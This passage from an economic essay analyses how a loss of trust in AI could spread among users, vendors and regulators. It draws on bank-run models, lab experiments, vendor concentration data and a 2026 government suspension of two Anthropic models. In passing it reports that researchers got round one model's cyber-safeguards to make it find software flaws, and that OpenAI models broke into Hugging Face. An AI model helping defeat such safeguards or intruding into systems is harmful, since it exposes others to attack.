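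Buyers of German cars had slightly more reason to care what other buyers did, because a car that others avoid loses resale value. But this effect is probably small, and it isn't needed to explain why buyers switched to other makes.

Japan's reactor closures look more like a run because they came one after another, but their timing followed the inspection schedule. A shared fear of another accident is enough to explain why politicians kept the reactors closed. A local governor may have found it harder to approve a restart when no other governor had done so, though this is a guess.

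The grounding of the 737 MAX comes closest to a run on trust. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the day after its second crash, and Britain, the European Union and many others followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration said that day that it had no basis for grounding the plane, but did so on 13 March.

A regulator that lets a plane fly after most others have grounded it will get most of the blame if there is another crash, so c is high for a regulator. Grounding the plane costs the regulator comparatively little, because airlines and passengers bear most of the cost. But the American regulator said it had changed its mind because new satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two crashes, which would have been a good reason even if no other country had acted. The cascade also stopped at one model. Regulators did not ground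 older 737s or Airbus planes.

If a run on trust in AI does start, it may start among regulators, insurers and corporate risk managers before ordinary users, because these professionals risk more blame for acting differently from their peers than for being too cautious.

### The accidents that nobody remembers

These cases are all famous, which makes sector-wide damage look more common than it is. Suppose one serious accident in 50 causes sector-wide damage, and people remember all of those accidents but only one in 20 of the others. Then about 29% of the accidents they remember will have caused sector-wide damage, compared with 2% of all serious accidents.

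The toy industry offers examples of accidents that were forgotten. American officials announced 69 toy recalls in 2005 and 2006 combined, and Freedman and colleagues found that monthly sales followed much the same pattern in both years. Sales fell in 2007, but that took a wave of recalls, heavy press coverage and a hazard common to many manufacturers. Airlines also kept flying the 737 MAX after its first crash.

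A fairer test would take every accident above a fixed level of harm in one industry over a decade, including those that had no effect on sales, and measure what happened to competitors after each. It would also need a comparison outside the industry, such as the video games and books in the toy study. Studies that compare firms only within one industry can understate a loss of trust across that industry. Comparing German carmakers only with other carmakers, for example, would miss any loss of trust in carmakers generally.

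## Whether seeing others leave speeds a run or stops it

When a bank publicly drops an AI tool, other users may take this as a sign that the tool is bad. In the stay-or-leave model, that lowers their estimate of b, the benefit of staying. The departure may also harm them directly, for example by weakening the legal defence that using the tool is normal practice. This harm is part of c, the loss from others leaving.

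Either effect can occur without the other. If the bank left because it was closing down, other users learn nothing about the tool but still bear any direct harm from the departure. If it left because it had found a fault, even a user with c at zero has reason to reconsider using the tool. Outsiders often see the departure but not the reason, so their response depends largely on the reason they assume.

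### How two departures can mislead everyone

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) showed how sensible people can end up ignoring what they know. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and earlier choices outweigh each new person's own evidence.

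Suppose that c is zero and that, after an incident, a tool is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Each user runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and sees whether earlier users stayed or left but not their test results. Users stay if the tool is probably sound, leave if it is probably faulty, and follow their own test if the chances are even.

| User | Result of own test | Departures seen | Chance that the tool is faulty | Choice |
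|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty | 0 | 67% | Leaves |
| 2 | Faulty | 1 | 80% | Leaves |
| 3 | Sound | 2 | 67% | Leaves |
| 4 | Sound | 3 | 67% | Leaves |

User 3 can infer two bad test results from the first two departures. User 3's own good result cancels only one of them, so User 3 leaves too. User 3 would have left whatever the result, so User 4 learns nothing from this departure and faces the same choice. A thousand users could leave because of two bad test results. Even if the tool is sound, there is a 20% chance that a cascade of departures eventually starts.

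On the spillover view, a cascade can produce a genuine run. In a cascade, users leave because they see others leaving, even though their own evidence favours staying and no departure harms anyone else. Departures therefore continue after a shared reaction to the news would have stopped.

A run of this kind should be fairly easy to stop because it rests on little evidence. Suppose that after the first two departures, an independent evaluator who is right nine times in ten announces that the tool is sound. The chance of a fault falls from 80% to 31%. Even a user whose own test found a fault now puts the chance at 47% and stays. If c is large, the announcement may not be enough, because a user who believes it will stay only if they also expect the others to believe it.

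### Why public news differs from private doubts

Many firms can privately doubt AI without knowing that others do too. After a publicised incident, each firm knows that the others have seen the same news. Morris and Shin suggest that this kind of shared knowledge is why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers merely state the obvious. Traders learn little about the economy from such a statement, but they learn a good deal about what other traders are likely to believe.

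This weakens the earlier result that there is a single run threshold. That result relied on users having mainly private estimates of b, whereas public news gives everyone a common starting point. Let α be the precision of the public news and β the precision of each user's private estimate, where precision means 1 divided by the variance of the error, and both refer to (b + s)/c. Morris and Shin's condition for a single outcome, whatever the news says, is:

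α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)) ≤ 2π

If the left side is larger, a run and no run are both possible whenever the news puts b in some middle range. When private estimates are much more precise than the news, the condition for a unique outcome is roughly α² ≤ 4πβ. Because α is squared, the precision of private estimates has to rise much faster than that of public news to keep the outcome unique.

With c = 8 and private errors of 0.7, as in the earlier examples, β is about 130 and the condition fails once α exceeds about 38, which corresponds to an error of 1.3 in the public news. The news can therefore be far less accurate than each user's private information and still make two outcomes possible again.

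If the public news is as accurate as the private estimates, both outcomes are possible when the news indicates a b between about 0.8 and 5.2. In the earlier example, an incident that lowered b from 6 to 4 drove few users away, but if users learn of it from news this accurate, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria. Publicity can also help, because a run is no longer inevitable when b falls to 2. If c is 2 instead of 8, the same news leaves only one possible outcome, so publicity creates this danger only when users lose a lot from others leaving.

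The kind of incident probably also matters. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows its ordinary mistakes well, so a news story about one more should barely change their view. But almost nobody has private evidence about rare disasters. After a severe failure, most users would be relying on the same few reports, and Morris and Shin's condition is most likely to fail when that happens.

Users can also create public information themselves. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge a criticism that signals such as market prices, which result from the players' own choices, can help players coordinate and make several outcomes possible again. An app ranking is a similar signal. Morris and Shin also raise the question of what the "noisy" signals in these models correspond to in real life. For AI, nobody has measured how precise either kind of signal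 is.

### What depositors do when they can see each other

In 2007 a customer queuing to withdraw money from Northern Rock, a British bank, said, "If everyone else does it, it becomes the right thing to do." Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García (2013), in *Do Social Networks Prevent or Promote Bank Runs?*, tested this idea with 48 students in Spain. Each bank had three depositors, two students and a computer, who decided in turn whether to withdraw. The computer always withdrew, like a depositor who urgently needs cash, but the students could not tell whether a withdrawal was the computer's or the other student's.

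The first two to withdraw got 50 pesetas each, and a third got 20. If both students stayed, they got 70 each, but a student who stayed alone got 30. Over 15 rounds, the researchers varied who could see whose choice, and counted a run whenever at least one student withdrew.

In theory, there should be no run if the second depositor can see the first one's choice. A student who goes first should stay, knowing that the second depositor will see this and have good reason to do the same. A first depositor who withdraws must therefore be the computer, so the second has no reason to panic.

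Runs occurred in 27% of cases when the second depositor could see what the first did, and in 51% when they could not. Much of this reduction came from students who went first and knew that someone would see them stay. Seeing the first depositor stay made a run less likely, but when the computer went first, letting the second depositor see its withdrawal made a run more likely.

*Panic bank runs* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia, 2017) measured this reaction more directly in a later experiment with 156 participants. The experiment used almost the same payments and asked each participant what they would do in each position. In the second position, 57.7% said they would withdraw after seeing a withdrawal, but only 5.1% after seeing someone stay.

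Participants seem to have misread the withdrawals. Kiss and colleagues calculated from participants' choices that 73% of first withdrawals would come from the depositor who had to withdraw. But when they asked 84 of the participants, only 35% thought a forced withdrawal was more likely than a voluntary one, and 48% thought the two equally likely. Given the choices participants actually made, staying after seeing a withdrawal would have earned about 57 on average, compared with 50 for withdrawing. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would have expected about 48 from staying, so withdrawing made sense given that belief. However, participants' stated beliefs did not significantly predict whether they withdrew.

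AI users could make the same mistake. Other firms might take JPMorganChase's block on Claude in Hong Kong as a judgement on the model, even if the bank's reason didn't apply to them. A company that leaves for a reason specific to itself could therefore do less damage if it explains why.

### When staying is invisible

People who see a queue outside a bank can't see the customers who have decided to stay at home. Kinateder, Kiss and Pintér (2015) studied this imbalance with 66 students in *Would depositors like to show others that they do not withdraw?* Each bank's depositors were three students and a computer that always withdrew. A student who withdrew got 100, or 60 if everyone else had already withdrawn. A student who stayed got 125 if all three students stayed, and 70 otherwise. Nobody knew their place in the queue.

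Half of the students could see only withdrawals. The others could also pay 10 to show later depositors that they were staying:

| What a student had seen | Withdrew, if nobody could show that they were staying | Withdrew, if people could pay to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 27% |
| One withdrawal | 61% | 39% |
| One withdrawal and one person staying | – | 33% |
| One withdrawal and two people staying | – | 9% |
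| One person staying | – | 15% |

From these choices, Kinateder and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one student in a bank would withdraw. It was 86% to 94% when students could not show that they were staying, depending on when the computer withdrew, and 54% to 71% when they could. These figures are rough because each half had only 33 students, and runs remained common even when students could show that they were staying. But 30% of the students who had seen nothing paid to show it, although fully rational players would not have needed to.

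In *An Experiment on the Causes of Bank Run Contagions*, Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2012) let depositors at a second bank see only how many people had withdrawn from a first. More withdrawals at the first bank could set off a run at the second even when the two banks' finances were unrelated, but fewer withdrawals did not calm the second bank's depositors. If AI users behave similarly, an exodus from OpenAI might alarm Anthropic's customers, but seeing OpenAI's customers stay would do little to reassure them.

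In all these experiments, people who stay lose a lot when others leave. In the three-person bank, a student who stayed lost 40 of a possible 70 when the other student withdrew. AI users probably lose much less when others leave, so seeing it should frighten them less. This makes the experiments weaker evidence of how large an AI run might be than of a difference in how people respond to seeing others leave and seeing others stay.

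### What happened when depositors could talk online

In March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) reviews the evidence on social media's role. It cites Cookson and colleagues, who conclude that Twitter activity fuelled the run and that banks more exposed to such talk suffered more. It also cites Cipriani and colleagues, who used payments data to identify 22 banks with run-like withdrawals. A few large depositors drove these withdrawals, and the affected banks tended to have weak finances. Social media therefore seems to have amplified a real problem rather than created one.

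Rajan and Ruaño then simulated the episode, with a language model playing the depositors at three banks. Each depositor saw the bank's finances, the last round's withdrawals and posts by other depositors. Silicon Valley Bank's decline followed a script, and the question was whether First Republic, a healthier bank, would fail too. They ran each of these settings 20 times:

| What could spread the panic | Runs of the simulation in which First Republic failed |
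|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| News about Silicon Valley Bank | 5% |
| Talk among each bank's own depositors | 5% |
| Depositors with accounts at both banks | 20% |
| Shared depositors and talk | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Each channel had little effect alone, but shared depositors brought the panic to First Republic, where talk then spread it. Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point when the strength of the news channel reaches about 0.10, compared with their estimate of 0.30 for its real strength. This tipping point looks less well supported, because First Republic already failed in most simulations with the other two channels and no news.

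Many AI users have accounts with several vendors, so they could spread alarm from one to another in the same way. But these users can also switch most easily. The simulation leaves out switching, because money that depositors withdraw disappears instead of moving to another bank. So it is better at showing how alarm spreads than at predicting what people who already have a second chatbot would do.

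A vendor might interrupt the spread by contacting its customers directly. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, another study with simulated depositors, found that strong, personalised reassurance from the bank substantially reduced their intention to withdraw after a viral panic post. A private message has a weakness in a coordination game, though, because the customer who gets it can't tell whether others have received and believed the same message.

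### Changing one's mind

The basic stay-or-leave model lets users decide only once, but most AI users can come back. *Running Out of Bank Runs* (Libich, Nguyen and Kiss, 2023) models depositors who first choose at the same time, then each have some chance of changing their choice after seeing what the others did. This chance differs between depositors, and everyone knows the differences in advance.

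Runs become less likely if some depositors are very flexible and others are not. An inflexible depositor can safely stay, knowing that flexible ones who panic and leave will see that the inflexible one stayed, and return. Flexible depositors know that inflexible ones are unlikely to join a run later, so they have a reason to return, or not to leave at all. If everyone is about equally flexible, this reasoning may fail and a run remains possible.

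Business customers with long contracts could correspond to the inflexible depositors, and consumers to the flexible ones. With b = 4, c = 8 and s = 1, leaving is better only if more than 62.5% of users leave. If contracts keep half of all users in place, at most 50% can leave. Staying is then worth at least 0 and leaving is worth −1, so the other half should stay too. With b = 2, contracts would have to keep more than 62.5% of users in place to have the same effect.

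This adds to the case that long contracts protect against runs, but only if people know about the contracts and the customers keep using the product. A firm that keeps paying for a tool it has told its staff not to use would reassure investors more than it would reassure other users.

Libich and colleagues also describe a months-long run in Turkey in 2001. Many depositors withdrew only after seeing others do so, and many later brought their money back. A run on AI could reverse faster, because a consumer can reinstall an app in a minute, but a bank that has rebuilt its systems around another supplier or its own staff would take much longer to return.

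### Why departures may peak after the fault is fixed

Users may also leave late. Amouzgar (2026), in *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress*, simulates a card payment failure in which customers remember their own failed payments and pick up a sense of danger from shops and friends. Customers withdraw money from their bank only when both are strong enough. Shops keep their "cash only" notices up for some time after the cards work again.

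A simple example shows how this causes a delay. Suppose a customer's bad memories fade by 20% an hour, and each hour adds 0.3 times the share of payments that fail:

| Hour | Payments that fail | Strength of bad memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.35 |

The service is worst in hour 2, but a customer who needs a strength of 0.46 to act doesn't act until hour 4, when the failure rate has already halved. In Amouzgar's simulations, withdrawals likewise peaked while the service was recovering. When customers had another way to pay, fewer of them avoided the system at the height of the trouble, but total withdrawals were not always lower.

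Amouzgar did not fit the model to a real bank, and its slow memories and thresholds for action make some delay almost inevitable. The mechanism is still plausible for AI. A company's ban on a tool resembles a "cash only" notice, because someone has to decide to lift it, and that person takes the blame if the tool fails again. Some American banks were restricting their AI agents four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so a calm first week after an incident is only modest evidence that no run will follow.

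### What the public can see of AI users

Some kinds of departure from AI are much easier to see than decisions to stay. A public ban makes the news, anyone can see a fall in an app ranking, and a boycott can publish a running total, as QuitGPT did. A company that renews its contract usually doesn't announce it.

Suppose ten firms each run the two-in-three test from the cascade example and act on their own results. Six find the tool sound and renew without announcing it, while four find a fault and announce that they are leaving. Someone who knows about all ten should put the chance that the tool is faulty at 20%, but someone who hears only about the four and ignores the other firms will put it at 94%.

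A careful observer who knew that ten firms had decided could work out that the six not seen leaving had stayed. But outsiders seldom know how many firms have tested a tool, and a firm that has said nothing may not have decided yet. Kinateder and colleagues make the same point about depositors who are not in the queue.

Businesses that pay by use can also leave quietly, by sending fewer requests to a model each week. Outsiders will learn of it only when the vendor publishes its results or someone leaks them. This slows a run by hiding early departures from other customers. It could also make the eventual news more alarming, because months of private decisions would become public at once. The public learned of OpenAI's stalled revenue in roughly this way in December 2026, although no incident had caused the stall.

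App rankings are a poor guide to a sector-wide run because they compare apps with each other. When Claude overtook ChatGPT in early 2026, the ranking drew attention to a boycott, but also to an alternative. If every chatbot lost half its downloads at once, their order would stay the same, and they would fall only relative to other kinds of apps, such as games and shopping apps. Rankings therefore probably encourage people to switch chatbots more than to give up AI.

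Vendors already show that some customers are staying by publishing their total number of users. Audited renewal rates would be more useful, especially if published soon after an incident. Individual customers have less reason to advertise that they are staying, since this would draw attention to them if the tool later failed. For professionals who fear blame, as aviation regulators did over the 737 MAX, being seen to stay may raise c, so the calming effect in the experiments might not apply to them.

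An experiment could test much of this cheaply. Researchers could tell companies' technology buyers about the same AI incident, then show each buyer a list of firms that had left, a list of firms that had stayed, both lists, or neither. Asking the buyers to commit real money to a tool would be more informative than asking how much they trust it.

### When software makes the choice

A company could let software decide when to suspend an AI tool or move work to another model. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested how two kinds of AI behave in a similar game about an investment fund. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors had to choose between taking out 1 each and staying for a later return. Each withdrawal forced the fund to sell assets at a loss, which reduced what the others got. With a fund return of 1.1, for example, an investor who stayed got 1.1 if nobody else withdrew,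 but 0.72 if the other 29 did.

The first kind of AI used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. After many rounds, all 30 of these agents withdrew when the return was below about 1.12 and stayed when it was above. They behaved as though each of the others were deciding by coin toss. Morris and Shin's reasoning gives a similar threshold of 1.14 for this game.

These agents did worse when a good average return came with a risk of getting nothing. Early losses discouraged them from staying, so they had few chances to learn that staying paid on average, and they withdrew far too often. Useful AI tools that occasionally fail badly present the same problem. Software that learned this way might abandon them after one expensive incident, and copies of it at many companies might all do so at about the same point. In an earlier draft, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) warned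 that identical learning algorithms can converge quickly on one action, including a panic, though they added that this predictability could make a policy response easier to design.

The second kind of AI was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which reasoned about the game before choosing. The risk of getting nothing did not affect it in this way. But when a run and no run were both possible, copies with identical instructions disagreed. Some predicted that the others would stay, and stayed too, while others predicted a run or guarded against one. When each copy instead received a slightly different private estimate of the return, their choices matched the single threshold that theory predicts.

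If this holds outside the game, language models that all read the same news about an AI failure might lead some customers to leave and others to stay, for no reason an outsider could see. The result comes from a model released in 2025, and newer ones may reason differently. Anand and colleagues' language-model agents also chose only once and could not see each other's choices, so the game does not show whether they would follow a crowd. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, depositors could see what others did, and more connections between them made runs faster and more likely.

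Software would also allow less time to correct a mistake. In the cascade example, an evaluator's report brought everyone back, but a real evaluator might need days to examine a tool. Managers who have to call a meeting before dropping a supplier may still be undecided when the report arrives, but software that reacts within seconds to other customers' departures would already have dropped it.

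## How shared vendors change the risk

Ten companies can lose an AI tool on the same day without any of them deciding to leave, if all ten tools run on the same vendor's model. A shared vendor links its deployers in three ways:

- A defect in the model can reach every product that uses it.
- The vendor's service can stop, which takes the model away from every deployer at once even if it has no defect.
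- Outsiders who can't tell which product uses which model may suspect all of them, including products that run on a rival's model.

The third link is distinct from believing that all AI is alike, because someone who knows that vendors differ can still suspect the wrong product.

### Rarer and larger failures

Suppose ten deployers each need a model, and every vendor has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If each deployer uses a different vendor and the vendors fail independently, the chance of a year with no failures is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. At least one failure therefore occurs in about 18% of years, but all ten vendors almost never fail together. If the deployers share one vendor, a failure occurs in only 2% of years but affects all ten deployers.

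| Arrangement | Years with a failure | Deployers hit by each vendor's failure | Years in which all ten are hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten vendors, one deployer each | 18.3% | 1 | Almost none |
| Two vendors, five deployers each | 4.0% | 5 | 0.04% |
| One vendor, ten deployers | 2.0% | 10 | 2.0% |

Each deployer's own risk is 2% a year in every row. When deployers share a vendor, failures happen less often but affect more deployers at once, so the average number of deployers that fail each year stays the same.

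For a run on trust, the size of a failure could matter more than the average. Ten separate vendors have ten times as many failures as one shared vendor, so sharing makes a run more likely only if a joint failure is more than ten times as likely to start one as a failure at a single deployer. If a single-deployer failure has a 1% chance of starting a run, a joint failure would need a chance above 10%; at 5%, it would need a chance above 50%.

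The lower figure seems more realistic, because most single-company failures, such as Air Canada's chatbot dispute, had no visible effect on the sector. A joint failure is also worse than ten separate ones, because patients can go to another hospital if one hospital's system fails, but not if every hospital nearby has the same problem. Sharing a vendor is therefore probably more dangerous than using separate ones.

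But having many vendors is also risky. With ten vendors, two or more fail in 1.6% of years, nearly as often as the shared vendor fails. Chang and Rim's experiments suggest that trouble at several firms leads people to blame the industry, while after a joint failure they can blame a single vendor.

The example also assumes that a vendor is equally reliable however many deployers it serves. A large vendor can spend more on testing, but it is a more attractive target for attackers.

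### When nobody knows which model is inside

Outsiders who don't know that several products share a model will overestimate how much the products' failures reveal about other vendors. In the spillover example, users began with a 20% estimate that all vendors' models share a defect, and one vendor's incident raised it to 60%. If a single incident at vendor A makes three products fail, the right estimate is still 60%, but someone who thinks the products come from three vendors will arrive at 98%.

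Outsiders may also blame the wrong products. Suppose four of ten products use A's model, all ten have the same number of customers, and investigators find that A's model has a 30% yearly chance of an incident, against 5% for other models. A customer who doesn't know which model a product uses should estimate 15% for each product (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%). If an incident does 20 units of harm, the rise from 5% to 15% lowers b, the benefit of staying, by 2.

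Let customers' values of b again be spread evenly from −1 to 9, with s, the loss from leaving, at 1. The results then depend on whether each product carries a label naming its model:

| | Customers who leave the four products with A's model | Customers who leave the other six | All customers who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Labels | 50% | 0% | 20% |

The same number of customers leave in both cases. Without labels, most of those who leave give up a sound product, and most customers of the faulty products stay. The departures are also spread across vendors, which makes them more likely to look like a run and to alarm others. Labels would limit the damage to A and its deployers, so those deployers have a reason to resist labelling.

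### Whether sharing a model means sharing its mistakes

Sensible deployers can all choose the same vendor. In the ten-deployer example, each faces a 2% risk whichever vendor it picks, so even a slightly better product could attract all ten. None has a reason to consider that choosing the same vendor as the others makes a joint failure larger.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even if nothing breaks. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own less accurate human evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the candidate the algorithm ranks second. If the second firm uses its own evaluators, it gets the best remaining candidate on an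 independent ranking, which may avoid the algorithm's errors.

Under some conditions, each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, they make worse hires overall than if both had relied on people. This effect depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, so it mostly doesn't apply to chatbots or note-taking software. Even there, though, choices that benefit each firm can leave the group worse off.

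*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often different systems fail the same people. It divides the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both would wrongly reject the same 1% of applicants. If the observed figure is 4%, the ratio is 4.

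Systems trained on the same data were consistently more likely to fail the same people. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed, and depended on how developers had adapted it. A defect in a shared model may therefore reach only some of its ten deployers, so the 2% chance of hitting all ten is closer to a worst case. A complete outage could still affect all ten, because adapting a model doesn't help when it is unavailable.

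Sharing a model could also affect decisions about leaving. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, adapt Morris and Shin's framework to a market in which people and AI systems decide whether to run or stay. They argue that AI systems with similar designs and training data respond to news in similar ways. This makes investors' shared information more precise relative to their private information, which is the condition under which both a run and no run become possible.

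The argument is theoretical and concerns financial markets. It would extend to AI users if many firms asked the same model how serious an incident was. The firms' errors would then no longer cancel out, and a mistaken answer could frighten or reassure all of them.

### What the remaining vendors could absorb

Links between firms can contain a small shock and spread a large one. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proved this for banks that lend to each other. When shocks are small, the safest network links every bank to all the others, because many banks share each loss. When shocks exceed a certain size, that network becomes one of the most fragile, and banks are safer in clusters with only weak links between them.

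In a simplified version, ten banks can each absorb a loss of 1, and one of them loses 6. If all ten share the loss equally, each bears 0.6 and none fails. If the loss is 15, each bears 1.5 and all ten fail, whereas without sharing only the first bank would have failed.

A defect in a shared AI model spreads differently, because each deployer gets the whole defect rather than a tenth of it. The result applies better to customers who need a new vendor. Suppose five vendors of equal size each have room for 30% more work. If one fails, the other four each take on 25% more and every customer still has a service. If two fail, the remaining three would each need to take on 67% more. They could accept everyone and slow the service for their existing customers too, or accept only as many newcomers as they have room for and leave 22% of all customers without AI.

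Switching protects users well when one of five vendors fails. If there are only two vendors of equal size, the survivor would have to double its output, which would be very difficult while computing capacity is scarce.

### How concentrated the vendors are

Most business spending on AI goes to two vendors. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, by the financial services company Slash, found that Anthropic and OpenAI received 97.8% of Slash customers' card spending on AI platforms. This probably overstates the concentration, since card payments to AI firms leave out models that companies buy through a cloud provider. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, estimates that companies' spending on deploying AI reached $177 billion, more than four times the size of the market a year earlier.

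Many firms pay more than one AI vendor. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks its customers' spending, reported in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that 52% of American businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian found that 16% of all businesses on Ramp paid both, twice the level of a year before. The login company Okta, which has data on more than 20,000 organisations, found that most of its business customers used several AI platforms in June 2026.

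A firm that pays two vendors can't always replace one with the other. Kharazian notes that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. If each vendor has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, a firm that divides its work this way has about a 4% chance that some of it stops. A firm that can move all its work to either vendor has only a 0.04% chance that all of it stops.

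Even that figure assumes the vendors fail independently. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing capacity from Amazon and Microsoft, so a failure at a cloud company could affect both. If a quarter of each vendor's 2% risk came from a common cause, both would fail in about 0.52% of years, 13 times as often as if their failures were independent. Okta's count may also overstate the protection, because it treats Microsoft as a separate platform even though Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models.

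Financial regulators have worried about this dependence for several years. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) about reliance on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and ready-made models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) made a similar point and added that a supplier's failure would be especially dangerous if firms could not switch quickly to another.

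*Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that a third of the AI applications in use came from outside suppliers. It also found that 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it only partly, often because someone else had built it. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, which brought those suppliers under direct supervision. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

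These warnings mostly concern interrupted services and firms making the same mistakes, rather than loss of trust. But a regulator who thinks most banks depend on one model has a reason to restrict all of them after one bank's incident.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it.

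Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, from using either version. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

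Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards and using it to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, replied that weaker models, including some from rivals, could find the same flaws. But an official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. The official reason for the order therefore gave users little cause to doubt other vendors.

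Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the shutdown froze some developers' automated tasks and that companies raced to substitute rivals' models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The research firm Gartner advised companies to choose a replacement for each task themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's automatic switch to its older models, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a weaker model. Gartner thought the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

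Some firms first had to find out whether they were affected by the suspension. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for internal tools, sales platforms and other systems that might call the suspended models indirectly. If a company has to search to find out which model its own software uses, the public is unlikely to know.

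More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

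This was a forced joint loss of a service and not a run, since users had no choice and many were impatient to return. It did test whether losing a model would lead customers to leave its vendor, and Ramp's figures show no sign of that:

| Share of Ramp's businesses that paid | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |

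The May figures come from Сизов (2026), *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, and the others from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The June figures are calculated from the change reported in July. A business counts as a customer if it pays anything, so one that moved half its work elsewhere would still be counted. But a large exodus should have been visible by August.

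Fable 5 did not sell especially well after its return. In its first month back, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while OpenAI's best model made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp blames the price, about twice that of OpenAI's model, and Сизов also mentions complaints that Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days. Those explanations seem sufficient, but companies may also have hesitated to depend on a model that the government had withdrawn once, and nobody has separated the effects of these causes.

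The suspension did cause some spillover between American vendors, because foreign customers realised that Washington could cut off any of them. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that shares in the Chinese laboratory Knowledge Atlas rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, when the laboratory also released a new model. *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* (Marchandon, 2026) quotes the French telecoms company Orange as saying Europe needed a service "that will never be switched off on a whim".

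Orange and other European companies responded by adding suppliers rather than cutting back on AI. Several, including Siemens and Renault, said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, so the suspension probably sped up an existing trend. In the US, the shift to open models remained small. Ramp found that 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering such models in August, up from 6.1% in July.

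A longer and wider stoppage might have been more dangerous. With b = 4, s = 1 and c (the loss from others leaving) = 8, the remaining users do better by leaving once more than 62.5% of all users have left. Suppose a vendor with 70% of all users shut down, and the other 30% treated those users as gone for good. Staying would then be worth 4 − 5.6 = −1.6 and leaving would be worth −1, so the other 30% would leave too. A vendor with 10% of users could not have this effect by itself.

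Users whose service has stopped haven't decided that AI is unsafe, and most will probably come back. A hospital can still defend its use of AI as normal practice while other hospitals' tools are offline for two weeks. A short stoppage should therefore do much less harm to those who still have a service than if the same number of users had chosen to leave.

### Did customers leave CrowdStrike?

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a security vendor shared by many organisations, sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Many early headlines called it a Microsoft outage, so outsiders confused one supplier with another.

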